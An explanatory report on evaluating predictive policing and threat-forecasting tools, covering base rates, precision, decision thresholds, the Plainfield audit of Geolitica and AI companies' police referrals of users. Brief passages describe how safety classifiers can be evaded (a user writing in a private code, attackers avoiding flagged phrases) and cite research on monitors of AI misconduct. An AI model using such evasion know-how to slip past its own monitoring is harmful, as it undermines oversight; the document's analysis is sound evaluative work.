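# What audits of predictive policing teach about evaluating AI tools that forecast threats

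## Crime forecasts, threat forecasts and what an evaluation must show

Predictive policing uses statistical software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. American police forces began adopting it around 2009. Many bought or built such tools, used them for some years and then abandoned them, leaving records of their use. Journalists compared old forecasts with crime records, criminologists ran field trials, and inspectors general reviewed the files.

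That record matters beyond policing because governments and companies now use similar software for threat forecasts. A threat forecast is a prediction that a person, group or account will carry out an attack or serious misuse, or that an attack of a given kind will happen. Such forecasts cover terrorism, cyberattacks, shootings and the misuse of AI systems. Outsiders have had much less chance to check these tools than police tools, so the record from policing is probably the best guide to how to check them.

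### Maps and lists

A place-based forecast names locations and times at raised risk of crime. It relies on an old finding in criminology that crime clusters in a small number of spots. The most widely used product was PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021. Its developers borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one burglary makes another more likely nearby soon afterward. The law professor Andrew Ferguson described the method in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of a June 2024 workshop session. The software took in the type, time and place of past crimes, left out arrests, and marked squares of 500 by 500 feet on a map. Officers patrolled the squares or parked a car there. In Los Angeles it produced just over a thousand predictions a day, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

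A person-based forecast is a score for how likely a named person is to commit or suffer a harm. Los Angeles used a very simple one in Operation LASER, which began in 2011. The police department gave a person five points each for a violent crime on their record, a documented gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. This put too many people on the list for it to be useful, so the department added one point for every contact with the police. Someone on probation with an earlier handgun arrest would start at 10 points, and five street stops would raise their score to 15, as much as a violent crime on their record would. Officers received bulletins about the top scorers and instructions to find, stop and interview them.

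The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork inside the department, gave this account in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND said at the same session that it is debatable whether adding up points counts as prediction. Chicago's better-known list, which scored residents from 0 to 500 on their chance of shooting someone or being shot, did use a statistical model.

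Predictive policing rose and retreated in about a decade. In November 2009 a US Justice Department official told the first Predictive Policing Symposium, in Los Angeles, that its subject was "nothing less than the future of policing in America" (Thomas, 2024, *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures*). In 2019 Los Angeles closed LASER and Chicago closed its list, both after critical findings by inspectors general. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year, and the company, by then called Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast crime by profiling individuals. Thomas points out that the ban leaves out map-based tools and that the Act exempts national security, so it barely affects the agencies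 that make threat forecasts.

The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) reports the criminologist David Weisburd's view that the original applications "have come and gone". Forecasting has continued under other names. SoundThinking, a company that sells gunshot sensors, took over Geolitica's customers. In July 2026 the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, described prediction as one item in SoundThinking's wider suite of products.

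### Three families of threat-forecasting tool

Some threat-forecasting tools score people. An intelligence service may rank suspected terrorists by how dangerous they seem, and a border agency may rank travellers to decide whom to search. Little about such scoring is public. A recent American case is closer to traffic policing than to counter-terrorism. In a September 2026 post under Techdirt's *predictive policing* tag, Tim Cushing relayed a report by the news site 404 Media about Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of a specific crime.

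Other tools forecast attacks without naming an attacker. Analysts may estimate the chance of a terrorist attack in a given country over the next month, or the chance that criminals will exploit a newly published software flaw. These forecasts resemble the police map, with a country or a piece of software in place of the square.

AI developers run the newest family of these systems, which flag users who may turn violent or misuse a model. A flag can lead to a referral, in which the company passes a user's details or conversations to the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 and has promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, objected that the company gave nothing to measure the number against. The objection is fair,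 because 200 could be far too many or far too few. Anthropic also reported a Florida woman who had told its chatbot Claude about violent ideas, and she now faces a felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

### From data to outcome

Police tools and threat tools involve the same six stages: data, score, threshold, human review, action and outcome. Software turns the data into a score for each place, person or account. People review the cases whose scores pass the threshold and decide what to do about them. The outcome is whether the harm then happens.

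OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes one such chain. The data are what users write and how they behave in ChatGPT. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, raise flags. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, including the account's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Investigators assess escalated cases against structured risk criteria, and the company notifies the police if they conclude that the danger to other people is imminent and credible. The chain is weakest at the end, because OpenAI may never learn whether a user it banned or reported would have hurt anyone.

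A chain like this can fail at any link, and the failures look alike from outside. The threshold deserves particular suspicion because it is a choice, often about staff time, as the extra points in LASER were. OpenAI changed its own threshold. In a letter to a Canadian minister after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, it wrote that it had brought in experts several months earlier to help refine its referral criteria, and that it had made them more flexible. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the attacker's account, which it had banned in June 2025, on the basis of the same conversations. But a single case whose outcome is known is a poor guide to where the threshold should be, because it leaves out the harmless users whom OpenAI will also refer to the police under the looser criteria.

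What police do with a forecast matters as much as the score. LASER officers had wide discretion over what to do with the people on their bulletins, and so did officers in Chicago. Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. If police visit a man because of a forecast and he then hurts nobody, either the visit prevented the harm or he was never going to hurt anyone. A forecast harm that nobody can confirm because someone acted on the forecast is called a suppressed outcome.

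Much security software analyzes past events instead of forecasting future ones. Gunshot sensors detect shots after they are fired. The New York police use a tool called Patternizr to link reported burglaries and robberies. RAND's 2013 guide to predictive policing lists identifying past offenders as one of four kinds of prediction, but the R Street Institute rightly calls this more an investigative aid than a forecast.

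Detection and forecasting should be kept apart because a detection is already right or wrong when it is made. OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates whether a user is under 18. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can confirm their age through a verification company, but someone whom reviewers wrongly judge to be a future attacker has no equivalent proof to offer. The company's reviewers consider in the same sitting whether a user has broken the rules and whether that user may go on to commit violence, but a good record on rule-breaking is no evidence of skill at predicting violence.

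### Measuring a forecast

Evaluators can compare tools using a few standard measures. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people, and 20 of them later do what it was meant to forecast. These numbers are invented, and real attacks are far rarer than 20 in 1,000.

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the person | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Tool does not flag the person | 4 | 882 | 886 |
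| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all cases in which the forecast harm occurs, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. **Sensitivity** is the share of real cases that the tool flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 16 of 114, or about 14%. For police software, people often call precision the hit rate.

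Vendors can quote whichever of these makes the product look better. "Catches 80% of attackers" and "wrong about 86% of the people it flags" describe the same table. The overall share of correct calls is misleading here, because the tool is right about 898 people in 1,000, while a tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 980.

The **baseline** is the simple method a tool must beat, such as last year's crime map or an analyst's judgment. If an experienced analyst, also allowed 114 flags, would have found 12 of the 20 real cases, the software adds four, which may or may not justify its price. Comparing the software with random picks, which would find two or three, makes it look much better than it is.

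The table also depends on what counts as a case. For a crime map, a case could be one square during one patrol shift, and for a chatbot, one account over the next six months. More forecasts come true over a longer period, even if the forecasting hasn't improved.

### Four questions for an evaluation

An evaluation must show whether the forecast is accurate, whether it beats a simple method, whether acting on it reduces harm, and whom the forecast harms when it is wrong.

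Most research on place-based forecasting measures only accuracy. Of the 161 studies that Youngsub Lee of University College London and his colleagues found for a 2024 review, 155 did no more than test algorithms on past data. Such tests can still expose a poor tool, as when The Markup found that fewer than one in 200 of the forecasts it checked for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a reported crime. A good result in such a test is a reason to go on to the other three questions.

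Evidence from policing is mixed on whether algorithms beat simpler methods. At the National Academies workshop, the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe cited a Swedish study in which combining data sources improved forecasts of where crime would occur, but past crimes alone did nearly as well. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that their software gave them little new information. In Philadelphia, however, Ratcliffe and a colleague asked gun-violence officers and police analysts to name the most dangerous people in their districts, and an algorithm did significantly better than either group. One plausible explanation is that crime tends to recur in the same places, so maps of past crimes are hard to improve on, whereas nobody can remember the histories of thousands of people. Ratcliffe argued that the fair comparison is with what police do now, including acting on hunches, rather than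 with an ideal police force. Tools for counter-terrorism analysts should likewise be compared with what those analysts do now.

Whether acting on a forecast reduces harm depends on both the forecast and the response. Only six of Lee's 161 studies were randomised field tests, and only three of those checked whether crime had simply moved elsewhere. Their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. Even six slightly overstates the evidence on the software, since one trial dates from 2008, before the commercial products existed, and another was about traffic crashes. Lee took this to mean that a forecast has to come with a response that suits it. Hollywood similarly complained that officers in Chicago could not learn from a score why a person was at risk, and so could not tell from it what to do.

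A wrong forecast can harm the people who receive the extra police attention. "Predicting crimes in places where they don't occur is a destructive issue," Weisburd told The Markup, because sending police somewhere can itself lead to harm. In Pasco County, Florida, deputies made repeated visits, often at night, to residents whom the sheriff's office had listed as likely offenders, some of them children. The office settled a federal lawsuit in 2024, paid four residents $105,000, admitted violating their constitutional rights and permanently ended the programme. Scott Mourtgos, of the Salt Lake City police, warned the National Academies workshop of a subtler harm, that an officer who knows a person has a high threat score may be quicker to use force. An evaluation that counts only missed crimes and wasted patrol hours would leave out these harms.

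### Where the comparison with policing may fail

Burglaries happen every day in any large city, so a police force can check each day's forecasts the next day. Attacks are far rarer. A security agency may wait years for enough of them to judge a tool, and by then the tool, the staff and the threat will all have changed. Rarity also lowers precision, so even a tool with excellent sensitivity can produce mostly false alarms.

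Attackers also adapt. Burglars do too, which is why Lee's review checked whether crime had moved nearby, but a crime map works largely because the late-night petrol station and the vacant lot are still there next month, whoever the offenders are. Someone planning an attack who learns that certain purchases or chatbot phrases attract attention can avoid them. A tool that does well on last year's attackers may therefore miss this year's. Critics have rightly demanded that the workings of police software be published, but publishing how a threat-forecasting tool works may make such misses more likely.

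The best-tested police tools forecast where crime will happen, while many threat forecasts concern named people or accounts. Police programmes that forecast which people will be involved in crime are a closer parallel, but Brayne judged their effectiveness largely unknown because police applied them unsystematically and kept too little data.

Finally, a missed attack can kill many people, which is a legitimate reason to tolerate lower precision than a burglary squad would accept. How much lower depends on what happens to the people flagged. In the table above, the tool flags 98 harmless people to find 16 dangerous ones. Few would object if a trained reviewer read a conversation twice, but sending armed police to the homes of those 98 people may do more damage than some of the crimes the tool was meant to stop.

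## The arithmetic of forecasting rare events

The tool in the invented table above was wrong about six of every seven people it flagged, and attacks are thousands of times rarer than the harm it forecast. A few lines of algebra show how much that rarity lowers precision. Low precision limits what anyone can sensibly do with a threat forecast, even one from good software.

### From base rate to precision

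Among N people, the true flags number N × base rate × sensitivity, and the false flags number N × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. Dividing the true flags by all flags cancels N and gives the precision:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

This is Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence, here a flag. The figures from the earlier table give 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%, as before.

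Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. A classifier flags 99% of the planners and only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be a remarkable performance for software that reads conversations. Reviewers then read every flagged conversation and keep 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Planning an attack | Harmless | Share planning an attack |
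|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 1,199,999,000 | 0.00008% |
| After the classifier | 990 | 1,199,999 | 0.08% |
| After human review | 940 | 12,000 | 7% |

The classifier alone is right about one flagged user in roughly 1,200. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a real case by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 1.2 million, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 1,200. Perfect sensitivity would add ten true flags and barely change the precision, whereas a false positive rate ten times lower would make the precision nearly ten times higher. The number to ask a vendor for is therefore the false positive rate, to several decimal places.

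The base rate matters just as much, and in this example it is a guess. When real cases are very rare, precision is nearly proportional to their number. Wainer and Savage imagined a detector with 99% accuracy screening 300 million Americans, 3,000 of them terrorists, and calculated that about 999 of every 1,000 suspects would be innocent. With ten times as many terrorists, only about 1 in 100 suspects would be a terrorist.

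An evaluator can therefore make almost any tool look good by picking a convenient base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee misconduct by AI systems, at least states that it calculates precision at a base rate of 8%. That figure comes from the share of malicious queries among users, which the paper describes as only a proxy. The test counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70%. At the 8% base rate, a monitor that just meets both conditions has a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If the same monitor screened the 1.2 billion users above, about one in 45,000 of its flags would be correct.

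### What human review adds

Reading 1.2 million conversations at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, which about 50 people could do in a year of full-time work. Their review would raise the precision about ninetyfold, to 7%. They would still refer nearly 13,000 people, most of them harmless. That is far more than the 200-odd referrals that OpenAI reported for one quarter.

The 7% precision assumes that reviewers dismiss 99% of the harmless conversations the classifier flagged, which are the hardest harmless conversations to dismiss. The classifier flags a novelist who asks how a character would get a rifle into a stadium because the words look like planning, and a reviewer reads the same words. Reviewers who wrongly keep 1% of ordinary conversations might well keep 10% of these. In that case, 120,000 harmless people remain flagged after review and the precision falls to about 0.8%.

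Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, found a similar error in a critique of American plans to search databases for terrorists. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery had told Congress that monthly screening with 99.9% accuracy could wrongly identify three million citizens a year. That estimate roughly adds up the monthly errors, as though each month's errors affected different people. But someone whose records look suspicious in January will probably look suspicious in February too. Repeating a check on the same data therefore flags fewer new people than the committee estimated, and for the same reason it clears fewer of those already flagged.

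Review corrects many more errors when the reviewer can learn something the software could not, such as whether the user owns a weapon or has published thrillers. That usually means collecting more information about the person, which reduces their privacy.

Evidence from police records supports having people check a model's output. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), language models labelled the incident logs of British police. The models found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of cases, but a correction based on human review lowered the estimate to 5.0%. Only one reviewer did the checking, so we don't know how often a second would have disagreed.

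### How sure to be before acting

Whether 7% is good enough depends on what happens next. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is a real case, C the cost of intervening against a harmless person, and B the net benefit of intervening against a real one. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. Acting is worthwhile when the gain is larger than the loss, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

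Pauker and Kassirer devised the rule for deciding when doctors should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it and writes the threshold in the equivalent form 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone healthy.

Suppose each response to a real case is worth 10,000 units, and each unnecessary second reading of a conversation loses one unit. These figures are invented, as are the other losses below.

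| Response | Cost if the person is harmless | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the conversation | 1 | 0.01% |
| The company suspends the account | 100 | 1% |
| Police visit the person at home | 1,000 | 9% |
| Armed police raid the home | 10,000 | 50% |

On these numbers, the classifier's 0.08% probability is ample reason for someone to read the conversation. The 7% probability after review would justify suspending the account but not quite a police visit, and it is far too low to justify a raid.

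The rule also works backwards. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore 10%, which implies that a missed cancer is nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a company that sends police to users with a 7% chance of being dangerous rates a missed chance to intervene as about 13 times worse than a needless visit. That judgment may be right, but the company should be able to state it.

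B is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that the response prevents, not all the harm of an attack. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Only patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack should take it. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would be 5%. Mild responses are therefore not automatically justified. If a suspended user opens an account elsewhere, and the benefit of suspension falls from 10,000 units to 100, the threshold for suspension rises from 1% to 50%.

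If the attack would kill hundreds of people, B is enormous and the threshold becomes tiny. If a successful visit did two million times as much good as a needless one did harm, police following the formula would visit all 1.2 billion users, because even before any screening, a user's chance of being a planner exceeds one in two million. But it is a mistake to treat C and B as fixed, because each additional visit does more harm if it is needless and less good if it succeeds. After the first few thousand visits, the police would have no time for real leads, and users would stop telling the chatbot anything that might bring officers to the door.

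People rarely measure C and B instead of guessing them, but *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) does so for a lower-stakes kind of flag. The experimenters inserted tags signalling doubt into a language model's reasoning, including reasoning that was sound. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, doubts about sound reasoning lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points. From that loss and the gain when the doubt was deserved, the paper calculates that a monitor's flags do more good than harm only if more than 56% of them are correct. When the prompt told the model to rethink, the loss was larger and the threshold rose to 59%. Nobody can run that experiment on police visits, but a company could at least count how often suspended users turn out to be harmless and measure how much the suspension harmed them.

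### Bounding the missed cases

Flags are easy to check because there is a list of them. The cases a tool misses are scattered among everyone it did not flag, and the usual way to look for them is to examine a random sample of those people.

A random sample of unflagged people can contain no real cases even when some exist. If a share q of the unflagged people are real cases, the chance that n random draws contain none is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for q gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large. By this result, known as the rule of three, an evaluator who finds no real cases in n draws can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/n.

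*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audits Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians who did not know what the software had decided read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000 real ones. Six contained signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the share of conversations in which someone at risk got no help.

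Only about 1% of conversations involved such a risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that Ash failed about half of the people who needed help. The result for the separate language model that the researchers used to flag risky conversations is just as uncertain. It caught all six cases, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. It also raised five false flags, so its precision was 6 in 11, or 55%. That is far higher than the 0.08% in the example of the attack planners, mostly because the base rate is about 12,000 times higher.

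For an event with a base rate of one in a million, a sample of 600 conversations is nearly worthless. It has about a 0.06% chance of containing even one real case, so reviewers would almost certainly find none even if the tool missed every case. Among 1.2 billion users, a bound of 0.5% allows for six million missed planners, though the example has only 1,000. To show that the classifier misses fewer than 100 of them, reviewers would have to read about 36 million unflagged conversations and find no misses. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,500 years of full-time work. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect rare but serious misses.

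The researchers' flagging model judged each conversation four times. In September 2025, a single vote to flag sent a conversation to clinicians if Ash's own safety classifier had not caught it. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so from December the researchers required three votes out of four. The share of reviewed conversations that showed a real risk rose from 16% to 51%. Because clinicians had already reviewed the September conversations with only one or two votes, the researchers could check what the stricter rule would miss. Ash had not failed to help in any of those 318 conversations, which puts an upper bound of about 0.9% on the failure rate in that group.

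A threat-forecasting team could likewise sample heavily from cases that scored just below its threshold, but this will not find people who look nothing like a suspect. One user of the chatbot Ash had devised a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge, and the safety classifier did not flag the messages when the user later wrote only in the code. The chatbot could interpret the code only because the user had explained it, which someone planning an attack would have no reason to do.

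### The case against mass screening

Computer security researchers worked through this arithmetic early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small network that logs a million records a day and has about two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only 20 records in a million are signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches a more realistic 70% at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could combine such a low false alarm rate with decent sensitivity.

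He also considered how false alarms affect the security officer watching the screen. If 100 alarms a day are false and two are real, the officer soon learns to ignore them all, even with enough time to investigate each one. He noted that burglars have long been advised to defeat electronic alarms during the day, when guards are used to false ones. The formula for precision does not capture how frequent false flags make the people who handle them less likely to respond to real ones.

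Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that software cannot learn what terrorists look like when there are only one or two major attacks every few years, each planned differently. Fraud detectors, by contrast, learn from thousands of known frauds a year. Marketers have millions of past purchases to learn from, and even so, more than 90% of the people they target don't buy. Jonas and Harper added that searching the whole American population with 99% accuracy would produce three million suspects, and that investigating them would take agents away from genuine leads.

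Their alternative was to follow existing leads. American authorities already knew two of the September 11, 2001 hijackers as associates of al-Qaeda, and one of the two was listed in the San Diego telephone book. Several hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers or a frequent flyer account. When the FBI finally began looking for one of the two, in August 2001, it assigned the search to an agent who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead and gave him 30 days to open a case.

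Jonas and Harper's most striking evidence is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, made after the September 11 attacks. He searched American records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorists, including ethnicity and religion, and ended up with 1,200 names. Five were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the list was wrong, but five in 1,200 is about 65,000 times the rate in the general population, and any security agency would have been very glad of such a list in August 2001. Their stronger objection is that Asher already knew who had attacked and how when he made the list. Even so, it missed the other 14 hijackers.

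*100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) reviews the literature and concludes that algorithms for identifying terrorists are ineffective, risky and inappropriate. Munk thought the ratio in the title was possible, while other writers arrive at 100 or 1,000 false suspects for every real one. Each ratio follows from the base rate and accuracy the writer assumes, so the differences between them are weak evidence about how actual software performs.

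### Replies to the base-rate argument

Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, answered Jonas and Harper before the US Senate a month after their paper came out. He accepted their arithmetic. His own example, with 99.9% accuracy and 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, yields about 300,000 false suspects. But he rejected the assumption that a single program would search one database once and ruin the life of everyone it picked out. He also argued that, although attacks are rare, software can learn from more common activities such as identity theft, weapons purchases and visits to training camps.

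One way to raise precision is to screen a group in which real cases are more common. If the classifier from the worked example screens 100,000 accounts that include 100 planners, it flags 99 planners and about 100 harmless people, so its precision is roughly 50%. A Chicago study that forecast who would be shot took this approach, starting with people already in police records. But the tool misses the 900 planners outside the group, so its sensitivity across all users falls below 10%. An evaluation confined to the group would not reveal this loss.

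The group also has to be narrow. The Intercept (2017) reported an estimate by Marc Sageman, who has interviewed hundreds of people accused of jihadist terrorism, that searching for 22 terrorists among Muslims would jail 250,000 innocent people, more than 11,000 for each terrorist. Limiting the search to Muslims barely raises the base rate because almost all Muslims, like almost everyone else, are harmless. Sageman also argued that policing whole communities feeds the hostility that leads to political violence. A useful group is defined by conduct, such as contact with a known cell.

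Combining independent signals can raise precision even more. If a second test were as good as the classifier and made unrelated errors, both tests would flag only 1,200 harmless users, along with 980 of the planners, and precision would rise from 0.08% to 45%. Real signals are never that independent, as with the reviewers above, but a purchase record and a conversation are likely to produce errors for different reasons. In Taipale's example, a shared frequent flyer account means little until one of the people sharing it has used a known suspect's phone number.

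In research partly funded by the Pentagon's research agency, Jensen and colleagues simulated this kind of search. They created 1,000 groups of five people, made 2% of the groups terrorist cells, and linked everyone to others, about half of them within their own group. The software scored each person imperfectly, then averaged that score with the scores of the people linked to them. The averaged scores ranked people better at every threshold, because an innocent person with a suspicious score was mostly linked to people with unsuspicious scores. A more private version looked up links only around the highest scorers. It needed the full records of about 10% of the people and lost some accuracy.

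The simulation made the software's task easier than it would be in reality, because two per cent of the simulated population were terrorists, whereas the paper says that even extremely high estimates put the real figure below one in 10,000. The improvement in ranking might persist in a real population, but far more of the flags would be false. Jensen and colleagues also point out that the method hardly helps against someone who acts alone, and that terrorists who know about it can avoid contacting each other. When the first score is wrong because of something friends share, such as a religion or employer, averaging makes the error worse by reinforcing suspicion of a whole innocent group.

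The remaining reply is to fit the response to the confidence in the forecast. Taipale wanted a match to open further inquiry and never to trigger serious consequences automatically. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a waiting time before anyone acts on an alarm, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

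Jonas and Harper had conceded that predictive searches might work on data already known to contain many real cases. Taipale quoted an earlier blog post by Jonas that recommended data mining for deciding which of several hundred thousand expired visas to investigate first. So the dispute was largely about whether agencies would limit themselves to such uses. Policing gives some reason to doubt that they would. LASER's scores proved nothing, yet they led to police stops that raised those same scores.

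## Checking past predictions against recorded crime

The easiest way to test a forecasting tool is to compare its old forecasts with what happened. An auditor needs only dated forecasts and crime records, not the vendor's cooperation. The best-known example is The Markup's audit of Geolitica in Plainfield, New Jersey, which also shows how easily people misread a low success rate.

### The Plainfield audit

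In January 2021 journalists at The Markup found an unprotected server linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website. It held nearly three years of predictions that Geolitica had made for dozens of police departments. To judge the predictions, the journalists also needed to know where officers had patrolled. Geolitica claimed that patrolling a square it had flagged deters crime there, so a lack of crime in that square could mean a wrong forecast or a successful patrol. The journalists asked 38 departments for patrol records. Most said they had none or would not release them, and only Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough to use.

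Plainfield's records listed so few visits to the marked squares that The Markup first set them aside as incomplete. The city had paid $20,500 for the first year of the software, but police officials explained that the department rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. They said that any officer who turned up in a marked square was there by coincidence. Plainfield had therefore accidentally carried out a silent run, a test in which a tool makes forecasts on live data that nobody acts on.

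The Markup's audit covered February 25 to December 18, 2018. In that time Geolitica's software made 23,760 predictions, 80 a day, each naming a square, a police shift and a type of crime. The Markup removed the 129 predictions whose squares an officer had visited during the shift, leaving 23,631. It then reviewed 3,066 crime reports by hand and found 336 of the types Geolitica forecast. A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type happened in the square during the shift.

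These rules mostly favoured the software. Geolitica's squares were slightly under 500 feet across, but The Markup drew them at 600 feet, which added at least 44% to their area. The shifts lasted more than 11 hours, which the law professor Andrew Ferguson thought far too long for software sold as a way to put officers in the right place at the right time. The data worked against the software in one way, because Plainfield recorded only the most serious offence in each incident. A burglary that ended in a killing would appear as a murder, and the forecast of a burglary would count as wrong.

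Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) came true. Some of the 32 overlapped, so they matched only 20 of the 139 robberies and aggravated assaults. For burglary, the success rate was 0.1%, and the predictions matched eight of 116 burglaries. Adding the visited squares back in did not significantly change the results.

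The Markup sent Geolitica its findings, its method and a list of questions, but the company never replied. SoundThinking, which was taking over Geolitica's customers, said it had not bought the prediction code. The closest Geolitica came to a defence was an earlier warning to the police in Elgin, Illinois, that its software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime".

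### What a random square would score

The Markup concluded that Geolitica did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". It didn't give a figure for how well random guessing would do, but a rough one is easy to calculate.

Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for about 465 squares measuring 600 feet on each side. During the 297 days (7,128 hours) of the audit, victims and officers reported 139 robberies and aggravated assaults. That is 139 × 11.25 ÷ 7,128 = 0.22 such crimes in the whole city during an average shift of 11.25 hours. The chance that one of them happened in a square picked at random was 0.22 ÷ 465, or about 0.047%. The same calculation for burglary gives 0.039%.

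| | Robbery or aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Geolitica's success rate | 0.56% | about 0.1% |
| Random square (estimate) | 0.047% | 0.039% |
| Geolitica compared with random | about 12 times better | 2 to 4 times better |

So the remark about darts is unfair, at least for robbery and assault. The estimate favors Geolitica in one respect, because several overlapping predictions could each be credited with the same crime. When each crime is counted only once, the predictions caught 14% of the robberies and assaults while covering at most 1.9% of the city's squares and hours, which is still at least seven times what chance would give.

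A low success rate was also unavoidable. The software made 80 predictions a day in a city with barely more than one crime a day of the kinds it forecast. Even a perfect forecaster making 80 predictions a day would have been right less than 3% of the time, allowing for the overlap between shifts.

None of this makes the software worth buying, because random squares are a very weak baseline. Some are parks or quiet streets where no officer would expect a robbery. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks, so a list of those blocks would catch crime at about 11 times the random rate. That figure comes from another city, and it overstates how well such a list would predict crime because the blocks were picked after the crimes were known. Still, it suggests that an ordinary map of last year's crimes might have done as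 well as Geolitica. Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in 2019 that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

The Markup's audit should have scored a map of past crimes under the same rules. Someone still could, using the spring's crimes to forecast the autumn's, because The Markup published its code and data.

Audits of person-based forecasts can leave the same gap. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* (Wilding and Burgess, 2026) reported on risk models built by Avon and Somerset Police in England. The auditing firm Eticas reviewed the force's performance data and found that a model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years. But if one person in 200 on the force's books commits a burglary, a precision of 10% is 20 times better than chance. The force replied that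 it had never deployed the model, and that an automated audit had kept scoring an old file nobody had deleted. Auditors should therefore find out what a log recorded before drawing conclusions from it.

A UK government study of models that forecast serious violence by people on probation provides the missing comparison with a model that has no skill. It measures average precision across all thresholds, and a no-skill model would score the base rate.

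### Crime captured per share of area

Criminologists have a standard measure that includes the comparison with random squares. The predictive accuracy index, or PAI, divides the share of crime that fell inside the marked area by the share of the city that was marked:

PAI = (n ÷ N) ÷ (a ÷ A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the marked area, N is the number in the whole city, a is the size of the marked area and A the size of the city. Marking squares at random gives a PAI of about 1. A map that covers 0.4% of a city and catches 10% of its crime has a PAI of 25. By the estimate above, Geolitica scored at least 7 for robbery and assault and about 2 for burglary.

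Researchers who compare crime maps often use "hit rate" to mean sensitivity, the share of crimes that were predicted (n ÷ N), rather than precision, the share of predictions that were correct. Geolitica's hit rate in Plainfield was 10% in their sense, because it anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, but below 0.5% in the usual sense of precision.

The index also works for people and accounts, with the number flagged in place of the area. The invented tool in the first section flagged 11.4% of people and caught 80% of the real cases, which gives a PAI of 7. The imaginary chatbot classifier in the second section would score about 990, although only one in 1,200 of its flags was right. A tool that predicts very rare harms can therefore have a very high PAI even when nearly all its flags are wrong.

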